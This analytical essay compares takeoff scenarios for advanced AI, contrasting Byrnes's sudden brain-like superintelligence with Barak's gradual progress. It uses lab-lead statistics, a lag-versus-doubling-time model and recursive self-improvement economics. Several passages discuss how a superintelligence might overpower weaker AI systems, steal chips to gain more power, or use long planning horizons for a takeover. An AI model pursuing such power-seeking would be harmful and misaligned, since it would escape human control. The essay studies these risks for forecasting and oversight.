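In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, describes a scenario that Yudkowsky popularized. In it, a small team builds an unimpressive system that improves itself into a superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Byrnes writes that most AI safety researchers now think this extremely unlikely or already disproved. He still expects something close to it, though in his version the system would not need to improve itself.

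He thinks that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, are the wrong kind of algorithm for superintelligence, and that the human brain proves a better kind exists. The brain's design is simple enough to fit in the genome, yet people with that one design invented farming, science and rockets.

Byrnes guesses that once a system of this kind did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take at most 30 more person-years of research and two calendar years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario based on LLMs in which the same step takes millions of person-years. He also guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system.

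He argues that LLMs get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but helps them little in going beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out from scratch, as AlphaZero did with Go. Most of the research would therefore go into making it useful at all. After that, it would need only a little more work to surpass people, and it might do so while its developers were still testing it.

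Byrnes doubts that weaker AI systems could restrain a new superintelligence. He thinks it could outbid or crush them all, even if middling systems had been spreading around the world for five years. Adding more intermediate stages doesn't reassure him, because at least one step would probably still be big enough for the newest system to overpower all the earlier ones.

One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* replied that a weaker version of the new algorithm would come first. Developers would run it in huge data centres long before anyone could run it on a gaming card, and they would combine it with LLMs or have it imitate people to get results sooner. The reader estimated that AlphaZero's method needs 30 to 300 times more computation to go from the level of a skilled human to far above the best human. A large AI company might have that much to spare, but a team in a basement would not. If this is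 right, a new method is more likely to help the leading companies than to put an unknown team ahead.

Cheap training would also make a lead harder to keep. Byrnes expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups will be able to train such a system in a couple of weeks. If the method leaked, the first group might have rivals within a month. Byrnes answers that power brings more power, since the first system to steal computer chips could use them to steal more. His argument depends on how much a superintelligence could do in its first few weeks.

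### Progress without a single moment

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak predicts that human-level AI will not arrive suddenly and that people will recognise it only in retrospect, as economists do with recessions. AI systems have graduate-level knowledge in some subjects and a schoolchild's in others, and industries adopt them at different speeds because their regulation and tolerance for errors differ. The company with the best model would therefore be unlikely to lead in everything at once.

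He says this forecast depends on the assumption that future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of today's. Byrnes rejects that assumption, so evidence about LLM companies can't settle their disagreement. Byrnes could accept every figure about the present race and still expect a newcomer to make that race irrelevant. The figures are better evidence on whether one of today's companies is likely to pull far ahead of the others using today's methods.

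Byrnes's prediction that LLMs would remain helpful tools, in the same class as search engines and code editors, looks weaker than it did in 2025. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop. No search engine can do anything like this, though the account is Anthropic's own and the achievement falls well short of Byrnes's test for human-level AI, which is to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help.

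### The race since GPT-4

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the summer of 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

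These figures are for models, and a company's new model can overtake its own older one. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, o1 follows o1-mini and o3-pro follows o3, and all four are from OpenAI. A company may therefore have led for longer than seven weeks. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 a score of 158.2, with a plausible range of 155.4 to 165.8, and the best Google and Anthropic models in the same table are both within that range. Some of the 17 changes could be noise, although leads that small are also a sign of a close race.

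Stanford HAI (2026) cites a leaderboard that also shows a small gap. People compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other on a scale like the one used for chess ratings. A 22-point lead means that people would prefer the top model's answer to the fourth-ranked company's about 53 per cent of the time. However, people voting on ordinary questions may not notice a difference that matters a great deal on hard ones.

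By the autumn of 2026 the leader depended on the test, as these percentages from Anthropic's launch show.

| Test | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 69.9 | 61.2 | 65.5 |
| Business workflows | 51.4 | 53.9 | 41.4 |
| Scientific work | 74.6 | 64.8 | 68.1 |
| Controlling a simulated robot | 64.9 | not given | 29.8 |

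IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the model scored 9 points more than GPT-6 Astra on the science test, which would put it at about 77 and ahead of Anthropic again. The robot test shows the risk of relying on averages, though. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored only 27.6 per cent on it, and the next version more than doubled that score.

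Models whose weights anyone can download are further behind. Epoch AI reports that from January 2026, the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, so the four-month figure may understate the gap. Epoch AI also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

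A follower can get this close with much less computation than the leader used. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that training it took about an eleventh as much computation as training GPT-5.

Developers still need computing power after training, both for experiments and for running copies of their models. A few American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, own much of the world's supply, and smaller developers rent from some of them. Two companies could have equally capable models, but one could be running ten times as many copies. An owner of data centres could also cut off a rival that rents from it. This concentration makes it easier for governments to see who could run a very large number of AI systems, but it also means fewer parties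 could run that many to defend humanity.

### What a four-month lag is worth

The importance of a lag depends on how fast ability is growing. If a follower is *L* months behind and ability doubles every *D* months:

leader's ability ÷ follower's ability = 2^(*L*/*D*)

One measure of ability is the time horizon used by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A system with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. By recent estimates, time horizons are doubling about every four months.

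| Lag | Doubling time | Leader's ability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 2 times |
| 7 months | 4 months | 3.4 times |
| 14 months | 4 months | 11 times |
| 4 months | 0.4 months | about 1,000 times |
| 1 month | 0.4 months | 5.7 times |
| 0.4 months | 0.4 months | 2 times |

In the last three rows, progress is ten times faster. If the lag stays at four months, the leader becomes about 1,000 times as capable as the follower. If the lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, the leader remains twice as capable.

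The follower's research would speed up too, but that would not necessarily shrink the lag. Suppose the follower goes through the same stages as the leader, four months later. When the leader's systems become good enough to make its research ten times faster, its ability starts to double every 12 days instead of every 120. After one month, the leader is about 9.5 times as able as the follower, after two months about 45 times, and after four months about 1,000 times. The follower then speeds up as well, but it remains four months behind.

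To shorten the lag, the follower has to get through each stage faster than the leader did. It can buy access to the leader's model and use it for research, hire the leader's staff or copy published methods. It can also train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, which is called distillation. Leaders have reasons to prevent this, and OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If a company kept its best research system to itself, rivals could neither use it for research nor distil it.

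If the leader's system had a time horizon 1,000 times as long as the follower's, the leader would not necessarily be 1,000 times as powerful. If the follower's system could manage a four-hour task, the leader's could manage one of 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. To do the same project, many systems limited to four-hour tasks would have to divide it into steps that someone can check. The follower might also have more copies of its system, more money or control of the power stations. A longer horizon would help the leader most in work that requires planning far ahead, such as a takeover.

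A small lead in ability can also bring a lot of power if it makes something possible for the first time. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws by itself. According to Epoch AI, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws that June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Other models may have found some of these flaws, but anyone who had found them first and kept quiet could have used them for attacks.

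### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

The row with the ratio of 1,000 requires progress to become much faster than it is now. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power. In their model, better algorithms affect later research in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, usually for the worse because researchers find the easy ones first. They also make AI systems more capable, and those systems help to find further improvements. Progress accelerates by itself if:

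*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Here *a* is the percentage by which 1 per cent better algorithms directly raise the rate of improvement, *b* is the percentage by which they raise AI capability, and *c* is the percentage by which 1 per cent more capability raises the rate of improvement. With made-up values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the total is 0.8 and growth gradually slows. If AI systems become more useful in research, raising *c* to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up.

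I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow once machines could design better machines. In this model it might not, even if AI systems did all the research, because ideas could become harder to find, or chips, data or computing time for experiments could run short.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on Epoch's index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that each point has actually raised it by 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, though they think this figure has been rising. With 14 points of progress in a year, a gain of 9 per cent per point would make research about 3.3 times as productive, and a gain of 15 per cent about 7 times.

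Even 9 per cent may be too high for research as a whole. The figure comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers. Anthropic said in August 2026 that its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Engineers can write code much faster without finishing projects much faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. If AI did 80 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would go only five times faster. For it to go ten times faster, people could do at most a tenth of the original work.

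That share is falling. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. The figure is hard to check because Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers three futures possible: progress could stall, AI could multiply what people do while they stay in charge, or AI systems could improve themselves without people. Anthropic places itself in the second, in which a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more.

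OpenAI seems to be at a similar stage. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI compared that level to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Hanson and Barak would expect two rivals to reach this stage at about the same time. A near tie is less reassuring if research then suddenly speeds up a lot, because even a one-month lead would matter.

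The one clear change of pace in the public record so far came in April 2024, when progress on Epoch's index became about 90 per cent faster. Since September 2024 the best score has risen in a roughly straight line. A strong feedback loop should eventually bend that line upwards, though Cunningham and colleagues point out that such a loop could also start and then fade as it ran into shortages. Even a short spurt could matter, because at ten times the present speed the leader would go through ten doublings in four months. But the resulting systems might be much better at AI research and little better at anything else, in which case the leader would gain less power than its test scores suggested.

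### Leads that outsiders can't see

Public rankings mostly cover models that companies have chosen to release. OpenAI abandoned its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, and Anthropic gave Mythos to defenders first. Both decisions may have been right, but each meant that a company had a model most people could not use or test.

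If a company spent six months using an unreleased model for its own research, a rival could match its public models and still be six months behind. At the present doubling time, the unreleased model would be about 2.8 times as able as the rival's. If progress were ten times faster, it would be more than 30,000 times as able. Holding a model back for safety can therefore increase the lead that Barak's plan depends on keeping small, unless the company shares the model with people who can use it for defence.

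Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could publish without giving away their methods. These include how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI systems produce. Outsiders could use these figures to notice an acceleration before a company released the resulting model.

### What would favour each expectation

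| What to watch | Evidence for a sudden lead | Evidence for shared progress |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the top | One company stays clearly ahead for a year or more | Rivals keep overtaking each other within weeks or months |
| Lag as progress speeds up | It stays at about four months or grows | It shrinks at least as fast as the doubling time |
| Gain in research productivity per index point | It passes 15 per cent at one company first | It stays below 15 per cent, or rivals pass it together and keep sharing methods |
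| Unreleased models | Companies use them for longer before release | Companies release them or share them with outside testers within weeks |
| New kinds of algorithm | A little-known system overtakes LLMs within a release or two | New methods first appear as modest improvements to existing systems |

The lag is probably the most useful of these, because the ratio depends heavily on it. If the doubling time fell from four months to two while open models stayed four months behind, the leader would be four times as capable as they are instead of twice. People could see the ratio rising well before it reached 1,000.

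Byrnes's scenario would give much less warning, since a small group could work on a new algorithm while LLMs stayed as close in the rankings as ever. One possible sign of it is a system that learns from its own experience as people do. Epoch AI tests for this by having models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, and as of July 2026 it had seen little evidence that they improved with practice. Gradual progress by LLMs at learning this way would support Barak's view, while sudden success by an obscure system with little training would support Byrnes's.
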